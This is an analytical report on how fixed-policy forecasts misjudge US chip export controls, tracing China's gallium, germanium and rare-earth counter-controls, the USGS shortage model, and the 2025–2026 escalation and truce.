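This example uses invented numbers. A control denies China 10 units of computing power a year for five years, so the total under a fixed policy is 50 units. Home production replaces none of the loss in the first year, 15% in the second, 30% in the third, 45% in the fourth and 60% in the fifth. The control also has a 70% chance of surviving into each following year, so the chance that it is still in force is 49% in the third year and 24% in the fifth.

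| Year | Fixed policy | With home production | With possible early end | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.5 | 7 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.43 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| Total | 50 | 35 | 27.7 | 22.2 |

The fixed-policy total is more than twice the total with both corrections, but all four columns agree in the first year, so someone who checked the fixed-policy forecast after twelve months would find it accurate. Lucas likewise argued that an economic model's success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy change.

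The two corrections overlap. Home production alone removes 15 units and a possible early end to the control removes 22.3, but together they remove only 27.8, because home production cannot offset a control that no longer exists. The example also assumes the two are independent, but if home production makes the control less effective, Washington may be more willing to trade it away.

The 27.7 in the fourth column is an average of very different outcomes. An official also needs to know that the control has a 30% chance of ending after one year and denying only 10 units, and a 24% chance of lasting all five years and denying the full 50.

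The result also depends on what China would have built without the control. Suppose it would have built half the replacement capacity anyway and used it alongside imported chips. Only the other half is then a response to the control, and the total with home production is 42.5 instead of 35.

The table leaves out retaliation costs because they are in different units. A car factory that stops for lack of magnets does not give China any computing power. These costs should be listed beside the total, as part of the cost of the policy. If retaliation cost the United States $10 billion, another invented figure, each unit denied would cost $200 million using the fixed-policy total but about $450 million using the total with both corrections. A fixed-policy forecast would put the cost of retaliation at zero, so it would make the control look both more effective and cheaper than it was.

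### When the bias runs the other way

Some responses make a control more effective than a fixed-policy forecast suggests. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says China's government has reportedly directed companies to buy Chinese chips and tools that are less advanced than the foreign alternatives. Suppose, in the invented example, that Beijing also forbids its companies to buy 2 units a year of weaker chips that American firms may still sell. China loses another 10 units over five years, which raises its total loss, after counting home production, from 35 to 45. If the ban also gives Chinese chipmakers enough new customers to speed up their progress, the extra loss shrinks over time.

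Withholding materials can also hurt the state that does it. Alfaro and colleagues found that after the 2010 limits, productivity in China's rare-earth-using industries fell relative to its other industries, while the reverse happened abroad. Thakare and Verma, in *How China’s Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification*, describe buyers looking for other suppliers after the 2025 restrictions. A forecaster who includes Chinese retaliation but assumes that foreign buyers won't change suppliers will therefore overestimate the retaliation's long-run cost. However, diversification takes years, so it does little for a carmaker facing an immediate shortage of magnets.

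A rival's response can also push other countries towards the denying state, for instance if they come to see the rival as an unreliable supplier. The evidence for this is thin for chips. *GPS-Bench* (2026) simulated the dispute over the 2022 controls, with AI agents playing 13 actors, including governments, chipmakers and toolmakers. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors, and the undecided states joined a Western supply bloc. This makes the idea plausible, but the agents' language models may have been reproducing accounts of events after 2022 from their training data.

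### What a fixed-policy forecast is good for

A fixed-policy forecast can be a legitimate conditional forecast. "If China keeps its current policy, American firms will lose $20 billion" is conditional, so a Chinese ban on mineral exports does not refute it. The error is to read it as the unconditional forecast "American firms will lose $20 billion," which would have to cover everything China might do.

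Budget forecasters often handle this problem well by stating their assumptions. The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Illustrative Policies That Would Increase Tariffs* (2024) first estimated that a 10% tariff on all imports would reduce US deficits by $2.2 trillion over ten years, following a long-standing convention of holding the size of the economy unchanged. Allowing for changes in the economy lowered the estimate to $2.1 trillion, and the report stated that CBO expected other countries to retaliate with similar tariffs. In June 2025, CBO stated that its baseline assumed the new tariffs would be permanent, so a reader who thinks they will be removed in negotiations knows which assumption to change.

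A fixed-policy baseline isolates the direct effect of a control, and a forecaster needs it to work out how much each response would change the result. It can also help compare two controls, provided Beijing would respond to both in much the same way. But if the stronger control is much more likely to provoke a mineral cut-off, the baseline can rank them in the wrong order, as it does for tariffs in McKibbin and Shuetrim's model when the chance of retaliation is high.

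### Omitted responses and unlikely ones

A published forecast can look the same whether its author never considered a mineral cut-off or judged one very unlikely. The cut-off has little or no weight in the result either way, but the two cases need different remedies.

If the author never thought of the cut-off, the author should search more widely by listing what the rival could withhold, build or refuse to buy, and by asking people who know the supply chain. Daly and Schneider found rare earths this way in 2021. If the author considered the cut-off and judged it unlikely, more searching will not help. The author should write down the probability so that others can challenge it and later compare it with events. If a cut-off given a 10% chance happens, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, and only a run of such forecasts can show whether the probabilities were too low. The author should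 also include the low probability when calculating the expected cost. In another invented example, a 5% chance of a shutdown that would cost $100 billion adds $5 billion to the expected cost.

Banks and colleagues describe one way to estimate such probabilities. The analyst guesses what the opponent wants and believes, works out the opponent's best action under that guess, and repeats this many times with different guesses. An action's estimated probability is the share of runs in which it comes out best. The procedure can correct a careless judgement about a known response, but it covers only the actions the analyst has listed, so an omitted response keeps a probability of zero however many runs there are.

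A longer list also tempts forecasters to assume the worst. Banks and colleagues criticise standard game theory for tending to assume that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, which leads to expensive protection against opponents who are often less ruthless or less calculating.

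## Gallium and germanium: the first mineral counter-controls

In July 2023 China responded to foreign technology controls by withholding materials for the first time. It chose gallium and germanium, two metals with small markets. American firms used about 94 tonnes of gallium in 2022, worth $194 million, according to *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), a US Geological Survey (USGS) study.

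AI processors are made of silicon, so gallium and germanium matter to AI mainly through the equipment around the processor. Gallium arsenide amplifies radio signals in phones better than silicon does. Gallium nitride switches faster than silicon and withstands higher voltages, which suits it to electric-car chargers, military radar and data-centre power supplies. LEDs and many data-centre lasers also need gallium. Germanium goes mainly into optical fibre, where a little of it in the glass core bends light more strongly and so keeps the signal inside. It is also used in infrared lenses for military sensors and in solar cells for satellites.

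### Why supply responds slowly to price

Gallium and germanium are by-products. Bauxite ore contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. When refineries dissolve the ore to make alumina, the raw material of aluminium, those with the right equipment can also extract the dissolved gallium. Germanium comes from the residues of zinc smelting and from coal ash. A higher price for either metal therefore raises output only if producers recover more from the material they already process. They could recover much more, since most of the gallium and germanium in mined ore goes to waste, but installing the equipment takes time.

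USGS used past prices and output to estimate how slowly supply responds to price. A 10% price rise brings about 4% more gallium and 7% more germanium in the short run, and about 5.5% and 12% more in the long run. Buyers also respond weakly, purchasing about 5% less gallium or 2.5% less germanium after the same price rise. When neither side adjusts much, a cut in supply raises prices a lot. These estimates are rough. The elasticity of gallium demand, for example, is −0.53 with a standard error of 0.31, so buyers' true response could be close to zero.

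### Licences, a ban and its suspension

On July 3, 2023, China announced that exporters would need a licence for gallium and germanium products, including wafers, from August 1. The Ministry of Commerce cited national security and named no target country. All exports stopped at first. Shipments to Japan and Germany resumed in October, as officials began to grant licences, but Chinese customs data analysed by the Swedish National China Centre show that direct shipments to the United States and the Netherlands did not. The Dutch government had joined the American chip controls in March 2023. The rules worked as an embargo on these two countries from the first day, though a forecast based on their text would have predicted only added paperwork.

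According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), licensing also made it difficult to rebuild stocks outside China, because each shipment needed a committed end use.

On December 3, 2024, one day after the new American rules on memory chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The same notice banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle" and tightened checks on graphite. It also barred other countries' firms from passing the restricted goods on to American buyers. This was the main change for gallium and germanium, because direct shipments had stopped 16 months earlier and Chinese exporters therefore lost hardly any direct sales of the two metals.

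China suspended the second clause in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in late October. The suspension was to last about a year, until November 27, 2026. Three days before it was due to expire, the ministry extended it by two months, to January 27, 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked its length to the timing of the trade truce.

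Exporters still need a licence, because the suspension applies only to the second clause of the 2024 notice and the licence requirement comes from the separate 2023 announcement. The ban on exports to American military users also remains in force. A Chinese exporter with a civilian American customer may now apply for a licence, but the ministry may still refuse it.

Suspending the ban did not guarantee supply in 2026. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that China exported 6,000 kilograms of gallium, all of it to Japan, in May, six months after it suspended the ban. Japan had received none for the previous four months because of a dispute over Taiwan and security, and its germanium shipments were still on hold. None of May's gallium exports went directly to American buyers, though one month's data cannot establish that they were shut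 out all year.

### The USGS model, step by step

USGS modeled how much the American economy would lose in a year if Chinese exports of gallium, germanium or both fell by between 10% and 100%. In the terms of the previous section, the model estimates *Y*(*x*, *r*) for several Chinese policies *r* but does not assign a probability to any of them.

To estimate the effect of losing Chinese gallium, USGS first worked out how much the rest of the world buys from China. Trade statistics cover only part of the flow because many gallium products share customs codes with other goods, so USGS traced the metal through refining and recycling. It estimated net imports of 159 tonnes in 2022, compared with 96 tonnes in the trade data. The rest of the world produced only 10 tonnes itself. Without Chinese supplies, it would be short of 144 tonnes after using 15 tonnes of stocks, or 85% of its supply.

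The price then rises until extra production and lower purchases close the gap:

*s* = *p*^0.40 − *p*^(−0.53)

Here *s* is the share of supply that is lost, *p* is the new price divided by the old one, and the exponents are the estimated responses of producers and buyers. With *s* at 0.85, *p* is about 2.6, and the rest of the world has 39.5% less gallium. The model applies the producers' response to the rest of the world's entire former supply, including what it bought from China, so countries that had been producing 10 tonnes a year produce 87.5 tonnes in the model. Part of the increase comes from closed plants, which the model assumes can restart after six months.

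The model traces the shortage through the American economy with an input-output table, which records what each of 405 industries buys from the others. All direct use of gallium falls within one industry, semiconductors and related devices, and the model assumes that only 7% of that industry's output needs the metal. It cuts American gallium supply by 39.5%, the same as everyone else's, and then finds the pattern of production and purchases closest to the original economy that uses no more gallium than is left. Output falls in chipmaking and in the industries linked to it. Finally, the model subtracts the higher cost of gallium from chipmakers' profits.

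| Total halt in Chinese exports | Loss of US GDP | Low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium only | $3.1 billion | $1.7–8.2 billion |
| Germanium only | $0.4 billion | $0.01–1.1 billion |
| Both metals | $3.4 billion | $1.7–9.0 billion |

The combined loss is slightly below the sum of the two separate losses because some industries suffer in both cases. Chipmaking bears 46.5% of the gallium loss, or about $1.4 billion, and the rest is spread over many industries, including circuit boards, car electronics and computers. Higher prices account for only 6% of the gallium loss, and nearly all of it comes from goods that firms can't make, which supports Akimitsu's point that the danger is losing the input. The gallium loss is about 16 times what American firms spend on the metal in a year.

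The high estimate for gallium assumes that only Japan, Russia and South Korea have spare capacity and that 9% of chip output needs the metal. Under those assumptions, the price rises almost fifteenfold. The low and high estimates come from different assumptions, so the range between them is not a confidence interval.

Even $9 billion in lost GDP is small next to the $77 billion in first-year sales that ITIF expected American chipmakers to lose if cut off from China, although lost GDP and lost sales are different measures. On these estimates, forecasters who ignored gallium and germanium missed only a small part of the total cost.

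The model assumes that each industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, so a telecoms company cannot replace fibre with a wireless link. It also assumes that different forms of gallium are interchangeable and that the firms that buy the metal absorb the whole price rise. The estimated loss is too low because the model omits devices made abroad, and so excludes the effects of a gallium shortage at an Asian factory that supplies American phone companies.

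The model's most important assumption for judging China's actual policy is that every country outside China takes the same percentage cut. China singled out the United States and the Netherlands. The American loss from a selective ban depends on whether buyers in Japan or Germany resell their metal, which the model leaves out.

### What happened to prices, trade and production

China stopped all exports for only about two months in 2023, but the model's most severe case is a year-long halt, so events did not test that case directly. The comparison is still useful because prices rose more than the model predicted even for a total halt. In the table, the observed prices come from the Swedish National China Centre, and the production and consumption figures come from Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*.

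| | Model, total halt | Observed, partial restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price | 2.6 times the old price | About 4.7 times at its European peak |
| Germanium price | 1.3 times the old price | 5 times at its European peak |
| Gallium production outside China | Rises from 10 to 87.5 tonnes a year | About 9 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025 |
| US gallium consumption | Falls 39.5% | Metal and compounds: 19.7 tonnes in 2022, 17.8 in 2023 and 19 in 2025 |

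The price comparison somewhat overstates the model's error, because it sets peak spot prices against a one-year average. But the model clearly overestimated production. The closed plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan did not restart, and Japan and Russia remained the only primary producers outside China.

The model's results for germanium depended heavily on stocks. In the model, stocks could offset a 58% cut in Chinese exports for a year with no effect on the price. Actual exports of wrought germanium, the worked form of the metal, averaged 60% below their earlier level, and the European price rose by as much as 400%. The price may have risen partly because the restrictions lasted more than two years and firms can use up a stock only once.

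Prices also rose for reasons unconnected with the controls. Argus Media's *AI-Driven Demand Surge for Minor Metals* identifies data-centre construction as a source of demand for both metals. Comparing European and Chinese prices helps separate the causes, since stronger world demand should raise both, while an export restriction should widen the gap between them. Much of Europe's germanium increase came a year after the controls began, when Chinese prices were rising too, so the controls probably explain only part of it. The gap is much clearer for gallium. Its Chinese price rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024 and later declined, while its European price rose by as much as 365%.

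American importers paid an average of $580 per kilogram for gallium metal in 2025, up 59% from 2023, a smaller increase than in European spot prices. High-purity gallium was still scarce in Europe half a year after China suspended the ban. SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe, Spot Trading Reaches $2,350/kg* (2026) reported the $2,350 price in late May, though for a purer grade than the one used for the 365% figure.

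China's exports of gallium metal averaged about a fifth below their earlier level from January 2024 to October 2025, when unwrought and wrought gallium are weighted by their 2022 volumes. Exports of unwrought gallium, the raw metal, averaged 66% below their earlier level and were near zero in 2025. Exports of wrought gallium fell by only 4%, and this was the larger trade, at 68 tonnes in 2022 compared with 26 tonnes of unwrought metal. Wrought exports in December 2025 were about 130% higher than a year earlier, according to Asian Metal's *Monthly Gallium Market Report Jan 2026* (2026).

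China's germanium exports fell further, by nearly 80% in two years. They were 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023, 18.8 tonnes in the same months of 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025 (Tolcin 2026, *Germanium*).

There is much weaker evidence that any of this reduced production. American firms' reported use of gallium metal and compounds fell by about a tenth in 2023, the year the controls began, but had recovered most of that loss by 2025. That measure excludes imported gallium arsenide wafers. Imports of those wafers fell 24% by weight in 2025. They fell much further in 2023, from 424 to 163 tonnes, but the controls were in force for only the last five months of that year, so they cannot explain all of that drop. USGS has published no estimate of American germanium consumption since 2021. GDP figures would not settle the matter either, because even the predicted loss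 from gallium is only 0.013% of American GDP.

### Replacement or rerouting

Some evidence suggests the metals were easy to replace. Gallium use in the United States has been fairly steady. Silicon amplifiers compete with gallium arsenide in cheaper phones, and a type of glass can replace germanium in some infrared equipment. Gallium ore is also plentiful, with more than a million tonnes of the metal in the world's bauxite.

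However, Schnebele reports that gallium-based chips have no effective substitute in many defence applications. New sources have also been slow to arrive. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but primary output outside China did not grow between 2024 and 2025. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987, and in November 2025 the government gave $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana. In 2024, the operator of a smelter in Clarksville, Tennessee was considering a $150 million project that it thought could meet up to 80% of American demand for both metals.

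The same smelter's history illustrates the by-product problem. It used to recover germanium from the zinc concentrates of a Tennessee mine that suspended operations in November 2023. The mine stayed closed through 2025, while the average European price of germanium metal nearly tripled. Investors in gallium face another difficulty, because China can produce about 1,600 tonnes a year but makes only 900. If it produced more, the price that justified a new plant could collapse before the plant opened.

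Trade data suggest that buyers coped partly by getting the metals through other countries. Direct Chinese shipments of germanium to the United States ended in August 2023, but American imports of germanium metal barely changed, from 22 tonnes that year to 21 in 2024. They fell to 7 tonnes in 2025, after China had also forbidden resale to American buyers. Tolcin attributes the fall to the ban. Belgium, a major supplier of germanium to the United States, bought much more from China once licensing began, but its shipments from China stopped in May 2025. This looks like rerouting, but Belgium also refines and recycles germanium, so the trade figures alone cannot prove that Chinese metal reached American buyers.

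American imports of gallium, by contrast, more than doubled in 2025 under the same ban, from 11 to 25 tonnes. The suspension came too late in the year to explain much of the increase. Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of primary gallium that year, so most of the imports must have been recycled metal, older stock or Chinese gallium resold by other countries. Available figures do not separate these sources. Consumers' stocks stayed at about 3.4 tonnes despite the increase in imports.

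Some users could therefore replace the metals, and others could still obtain them at a price. That does not mean the metals were easy to replace, because buyers who depend on resale remain exposed if China enforces its ban on passing the metals on. Germanium imports in 2025 are the best evidence that such enforcement can work.

None of these figures shows that the controls reduced the output of AI chips. The controls could hardly have done so, because they cover the metals and wafers but not finished equipment that contains them. The $1.4 billion loss in the USGS model is for the whole American semiconductor industry, including LEDs and radio chips, and doesn't isolate AI chips. A shortage would more likely raise the cost of a data centre's power equipment and optical links than stop TSMC from making processors. Even for optical fibre, the evidence of a shortage is limited. Fibre makers use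 germanium dioxide and tetrachloride, and American imports of the dioxide rose 55% in 2025, probably because buyers feared tariffs on Canadian goods. The fall in imports of germanium metal mainly affects makers of infrared lenses, radiation detectors and satellite solar cells.

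## Rare earths in 2025: escalation and the truce

China's limits on gallium and germanium did little measurable harm to American industry, but its April 2025 limits on rare earths led some carmakers to suspend production within weeks. Washington gave up some of its own export controls to restore supplies.

Most strong magnets consist mainly of neodymium, iron and boron. Makers add a little dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets stay strong in hot places such as electric-car motors. Samarium-cobalt magnets also tolerate heat, and missile makers use them in guidance systems. Chipmaking machines also need rare earths. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that lithography machines and ion implanters need heat-resistant magnets, and that yttrium compounds line the chambers in which plasma etches wafers.

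### April to June: from tariffs to chip software

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from around the world, including 34% on Chinese goods. Two days later China put the same tariff on American goods and began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covered their compounds and alloys, and magnets containing them. It left out neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets, as Sanderson points out in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI.

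Cui Fan, a trade-law professor in Beijing who defends China's position, has published a chronology of what followed, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. The United States and China each raised tariffs on the other by another 91 percentage points before negotiators met in Geneva on May 10 and 11. In a joint statement on May 12, the two governments cancelled those 91 points and suspended another 24 for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or cancel the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since April 2.

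The statement did not mention rare earths. Washington expected shipments to resume because China had introduced the licences after April 2. But the licensing rule did not name a target country, so Beijing could treat it as an ordinary security measure and keep it.

One day after the agreement, the US Commerce Department published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, the best-known Chinese AI chips. The department announced that using them anywhere would violate American export controls. It also warned companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models. It soon softened the announcement to a warning about "risks" but left the guidance unchanged. China's commerce ministry condemned the guidance on May 15 and again on May 19.

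CSIS reports that China then stopped all rare-earth exports to every country, but the customs data in Sanderson's study only partly fit this. Dysprosium oxide exports fell to zero in May. Magnet exports, which had been falling since April, fell sharply but did not stop.

Washington replied with export controls of its own. On May 23 it restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics, and blocked three shipments to China. By the end of the month it had told three large suppliers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers and suspended licences for sales to COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker. CSIS sees no clear national security reason for controlling ethane and describes the measures on both sides as bargaining chips.

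Trump and Xi spoke by phone on June 5, and their negotiators reached a deal in London on June 9 and 10. China agreed to review applications for rare-earth licences and approve those that qualified. The United States agreed to lift the restrictions it had just imposed and to license sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip it had barred in April. According to CSIS, Washington also committed, at least implicitly, to issue no new export controls on China. Nobody published such a promise, and the two sides later acted as if they understood it differently.

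### September and October: the affiliates rule and the reply

The tariff truce held through the summer, and on August 12 the two governments extended it by 90 days. Export controls continued to expand. On September 12 the Commerce Department added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry, and the next day China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips. Negotiators met in Madrid on September 14 and 15. On September 16 Washington listed 11 more Chinese organisations, and on September 25 China restricted six American ones.

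On September 29 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule. Until then, a subsidiary of a listed company could usually keep buying American technology unless the bureau had listed it too. Under the new rule, any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies automatically faced the same restrictions. Cui estimates that this raised the number of restricted Chinese organisations from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Some American firms complained that they could no longer tell whether a trading partner was covered, so they stopped dealing with it.

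China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" about an hour later. On October 9 it published seven announcements. Six put controls on rare earths, rare-earth equipment and technology, lithium batteries, graphite and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. The seventh blacklisted 14 foreign organisations. Most were defence companies, but one was TechInsights, the Canadian firm that took apart a Huawei phone in 2023 and revealed SMIC's 7-nanometre chip.

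On October 10 Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from November 1, along with export controls on all critical software.

A dispute over much cheaper chips was going on at the same time. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. On September 30 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block the company's major decisions, citing bad governance. Cui attributes the order to American pressure and the affiliates rule, which covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the Entity List. On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of them. China began exempting civilian buyers in November, after the truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November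 19.

Gregory Allen worried in 2022 that China would gain leverage over older chips, and Daly and Schneider included chip packaging in their 2021 list of things China could withhold. Both deserve some credit, although neither quantified the risk.

### How the October rules worked

The most controversial of the seven was Announcement No. 61, China's first formal rule imposing extraterritorial export controls. A company in Vietnam selling magnets to a customer in Germany could have needed a licence from Beijing. Under one of the rule's tests, the seller would have needed a licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value of a listed foreign-made product, such as certain magnets. For a $50 magnet, five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would have been enough.

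A magnet with no Chinese material could also need a licence if its maker had used Chinese technology for mining, separating or refining rare earths, or for making magnets. The rule covered resale of the Chinese materials too.

Beijing would in principle refuse applications for sales to foreign military users, companies on its export control list or watch list, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on applications connected with logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and AI with potential military uses. If Beijing had enforced these rules, it could have slowed supplies to the makers of the machines that produce AI chips. The Dutch toolmaker ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments, according to Geopolitechs.

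Nearly every part of the package has an American counterpart, and the newsletter matches several of them provision by provision.

| Subject | China, October 2025 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled content in foreign goods | Threshold of 0.1% of value | Usually 25%, sometimes 10%; zero for some advanced computing goods since 2022 |
| Foreign goods made with home technology | Rare-earth mining, refining, magnet-making and recycling | Foreign direct product rule, covering many technologies |
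| Subsidiaries | Those at least half owned by listed companies | The same, under the affiliates rule |
| Chip limits | 14 nanometres; 256 layers of memory | 14 or 16 nanometres; 128 layers, in the 2022 rules |
| Help from citizens | No unlicensed help for foreign rare-earth projects | No unlicensed help for advanced Chinese chipmaking |

Cui argues that China's controls were reciprocal, and restrained compared with American ones. China controls just over 900 items and the United States more than 3,000. In October 2025 China's control list had 82 organisations on it, 74 of them American, so its ownership rule covered a few dozen affiliates at most. A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations whom Cui quotes saw a clear escalation. The critic argued that to match the Chinese rule, Washington would have to require a licence for every sale worldwide of any chip made with American technology.

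The American rules cover far more goods but aim mainly at China and a few other countries. The Chinese rule covered one group of materials but applied to all countries, including those with no part in the dispute. Korean and German manufacturers were therefore subject to it regardless of how many American companies China had listed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was taking on the world and called on allies to unite against it.

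An American official also complained that China could not have written such complicated rules in two weeks and that the affiliates rule was an excuse. Cui agrees that the preparation took longer. The Communist Party called for laws with extraterritorial reach in 2019. The government published the provision behind Announcement No. 61 in October 2024, and Geopolitechs wrote about its resemblance to the American foreign direct product rule a day later. The provision took effect that December. According to South Korean press reports, China also tried extraterritorial restrictions informally after the April 2025 controls, sending letters that told Korean manufacturers not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths.

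Forecasters could have predicted the form of China's October export controls a year ahead, though not the date. The American regulations were a reasonable guide to what the controls would look like.

### What each side suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed on a one-year truce. Trump dropped the 100% tariff. On November 7 China suspended its six October announcements on goods and technology, which did not include the blacklisting of TechInsights and the others. The United States suspended the affiliates rule on November 10.

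Most of China's October rules had never taken effect. The controls on batteries, superhard materials, rare-earth equipment and five more rare earths were due to start on November 8, and the rules on foreign-made goods on December 1. Only the controls on technology and on resale of Chinese materials had begun, and they lasted about four weeks. China therefore obtained the suspension of the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks, largely by suspending measures that it had only announced.

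The April licences stayed in place. Sanderson infers from this that the April and October measures had different purposes, and expects China to keep the April ones whatever happens in the trade talks. But AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that the United States believes the Busan deal was meant to lift the restrictions China introduced during the 2025 tariff fight. This disagreement has strained the truce ever since. On November 6, 2026, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told China's lead negotiator that Beijing had to carry out its commitments, particularly on rare earths and farm purchases.

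Three days later, just before the suspensions expired, the two governments extended them by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives January 10, 2027, as the new end date for the suspension of the October controls. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets the same date for the American rule. China also extended its suspension of an April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, but exporters still need a licence to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

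| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| China: licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force | No suspension |
| China: six announcements of October 9, 2025 | Not in force | January 10, 2027 |
| China: ban on gallium and germanium sales to the US | Not in force; licences still required | January 27, 2027 |
| US: chip, memory and equipment rules, 2022–24 | In force | No suspension |
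| US: affiliates rule, September 2025 | Not in force | January 10, 2027 |

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The next day Greer said that the two sides had not agreed on a further extension and that China must first ship rare earths faster and in larger amounts, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, less than four weeks before the truce runs out.

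### Effects on magnets, cars and defence suppliers

China exported more magnets in 2025 than in 2024, and its exports of rare earths in all forms rose 12.9% to a record 62,585 tonnes. A forecaster who checked only these annual totals would miss the escalation during the year.

Monthly figures, however, show that magnet exports fell sharply in April and May. Manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Asia faced acute shortages. Some car and industrial companies ran their factories below capacity, and several temporarily stopped production lines. The European association of car-parts makers reported "significant disruption". Exports recovered after Chinese officials began granting licences. Sanderson concludes that delay was the biggest problem for British companies in 2025, and that supplies never stopped completely.

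The recovery was uneven. Sanderson cites data showing that magnet exports to the United States had returned to their 2024 average by July 2025. But CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that American imports never returned to 2024 levels. Both could be right if July's recovery did not last, and CSIS describes large monthly swings. In November 2025, after the truce, magnet shipments to Europe were 60% higher than a year earlier while American imports fell 11%.

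The gap persisted into 2026. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes record worldwide exports in the first half of the year alongside restricted supplies to the United States. In August China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to American buyers, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (MiningMX, 2026). The fall came a month before a summit in Washington, but the monthly figures are too volatile for one of them to show that Beijing ordered it.

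Raw materials were much harder to get than finished magnets. China exported 17 tons of yttrium to the United States between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls, a fall of about 95%. Shipments reached 20 tons in February 2026, less than a third of the amount in January 2025. Aircraft-engine makers use yttrium in coatings that keep parts from melting. CSIS reports that manufacturers are rationing it and may have to pause production of some goods.

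Selling magnets while holding back the rare earths needed to make them suits China's industrial policy. A foreign magnet maker without dysprosium loses business to Chinese competitors, and a foreign carmaker that can buy Chinese magnets has less reason to pay for an alternative supplier. If this was the aim, a large fall in magnet exports was more likely to be temporary than a fall in oxide exports, and this is what happened.

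Defence suppliers are worse off than carmakers because China will not license sales for military use. German carmakers had to promise in a letter, for each batch of magnets, not to use them for military purposes. Applicants must also describe their products and customers in detail. Sanderson thinks the Chinese government now knows more about some Western supply chains than the companies in them do, which would help it choose targets for any later restriction.

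The Pentagon is also trying to end this trade by barring its suppliers from using rare-earth magnets from China, starting January 1, 2027. CSIS doubts that they can all comply in time. CSIS counts more than $7.3 billion in US government commitments to rare-earth projects, including a $400 million stake in the mining company MP Materials and a guaranteed minimum price of $110 per kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities. These projects will eventually weaken China's position, but in 2025 the United States still imported about two-thirds of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used, and 71% of those imports came from China.

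### Which American measure provoked which reply

To learn from 2025, a forecaster has to decide what China was responding to each time, and the sources disagree about some of the cases.

| Chinese measure | What came just before | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 4 | US tariffs, April 2 | Strong, but China had other reasons too |
| Fall in exports, May | Ascend guidance, May 13 | Uncertain; exports were already falling |
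| Investigation of US analog chips, September 13 | Entity List additions, September 12 | Strong |
| Rare-earth and other controls, October 9 | Affiliates rule, September 29 | Strong on timing and form |
| Ban on dual-use exports to Japan's military, January 2026 | Japanese prime minister's remarks on defending Taiwan | Strong; no US measure involved |

China's April licensing requirements for rare earths were a response to tariffs far more than to chip controls. China announced them on April 4, two days after the United States announced its tariffs and the same day China announced its own. The United States had issued no major chip rule that week. CSIS's one-year review names semiconductor controls as a cause alongside tariffs, and years of restrictions must have given China a reason to prepare such a measure, but they do not explain why China used it that day.

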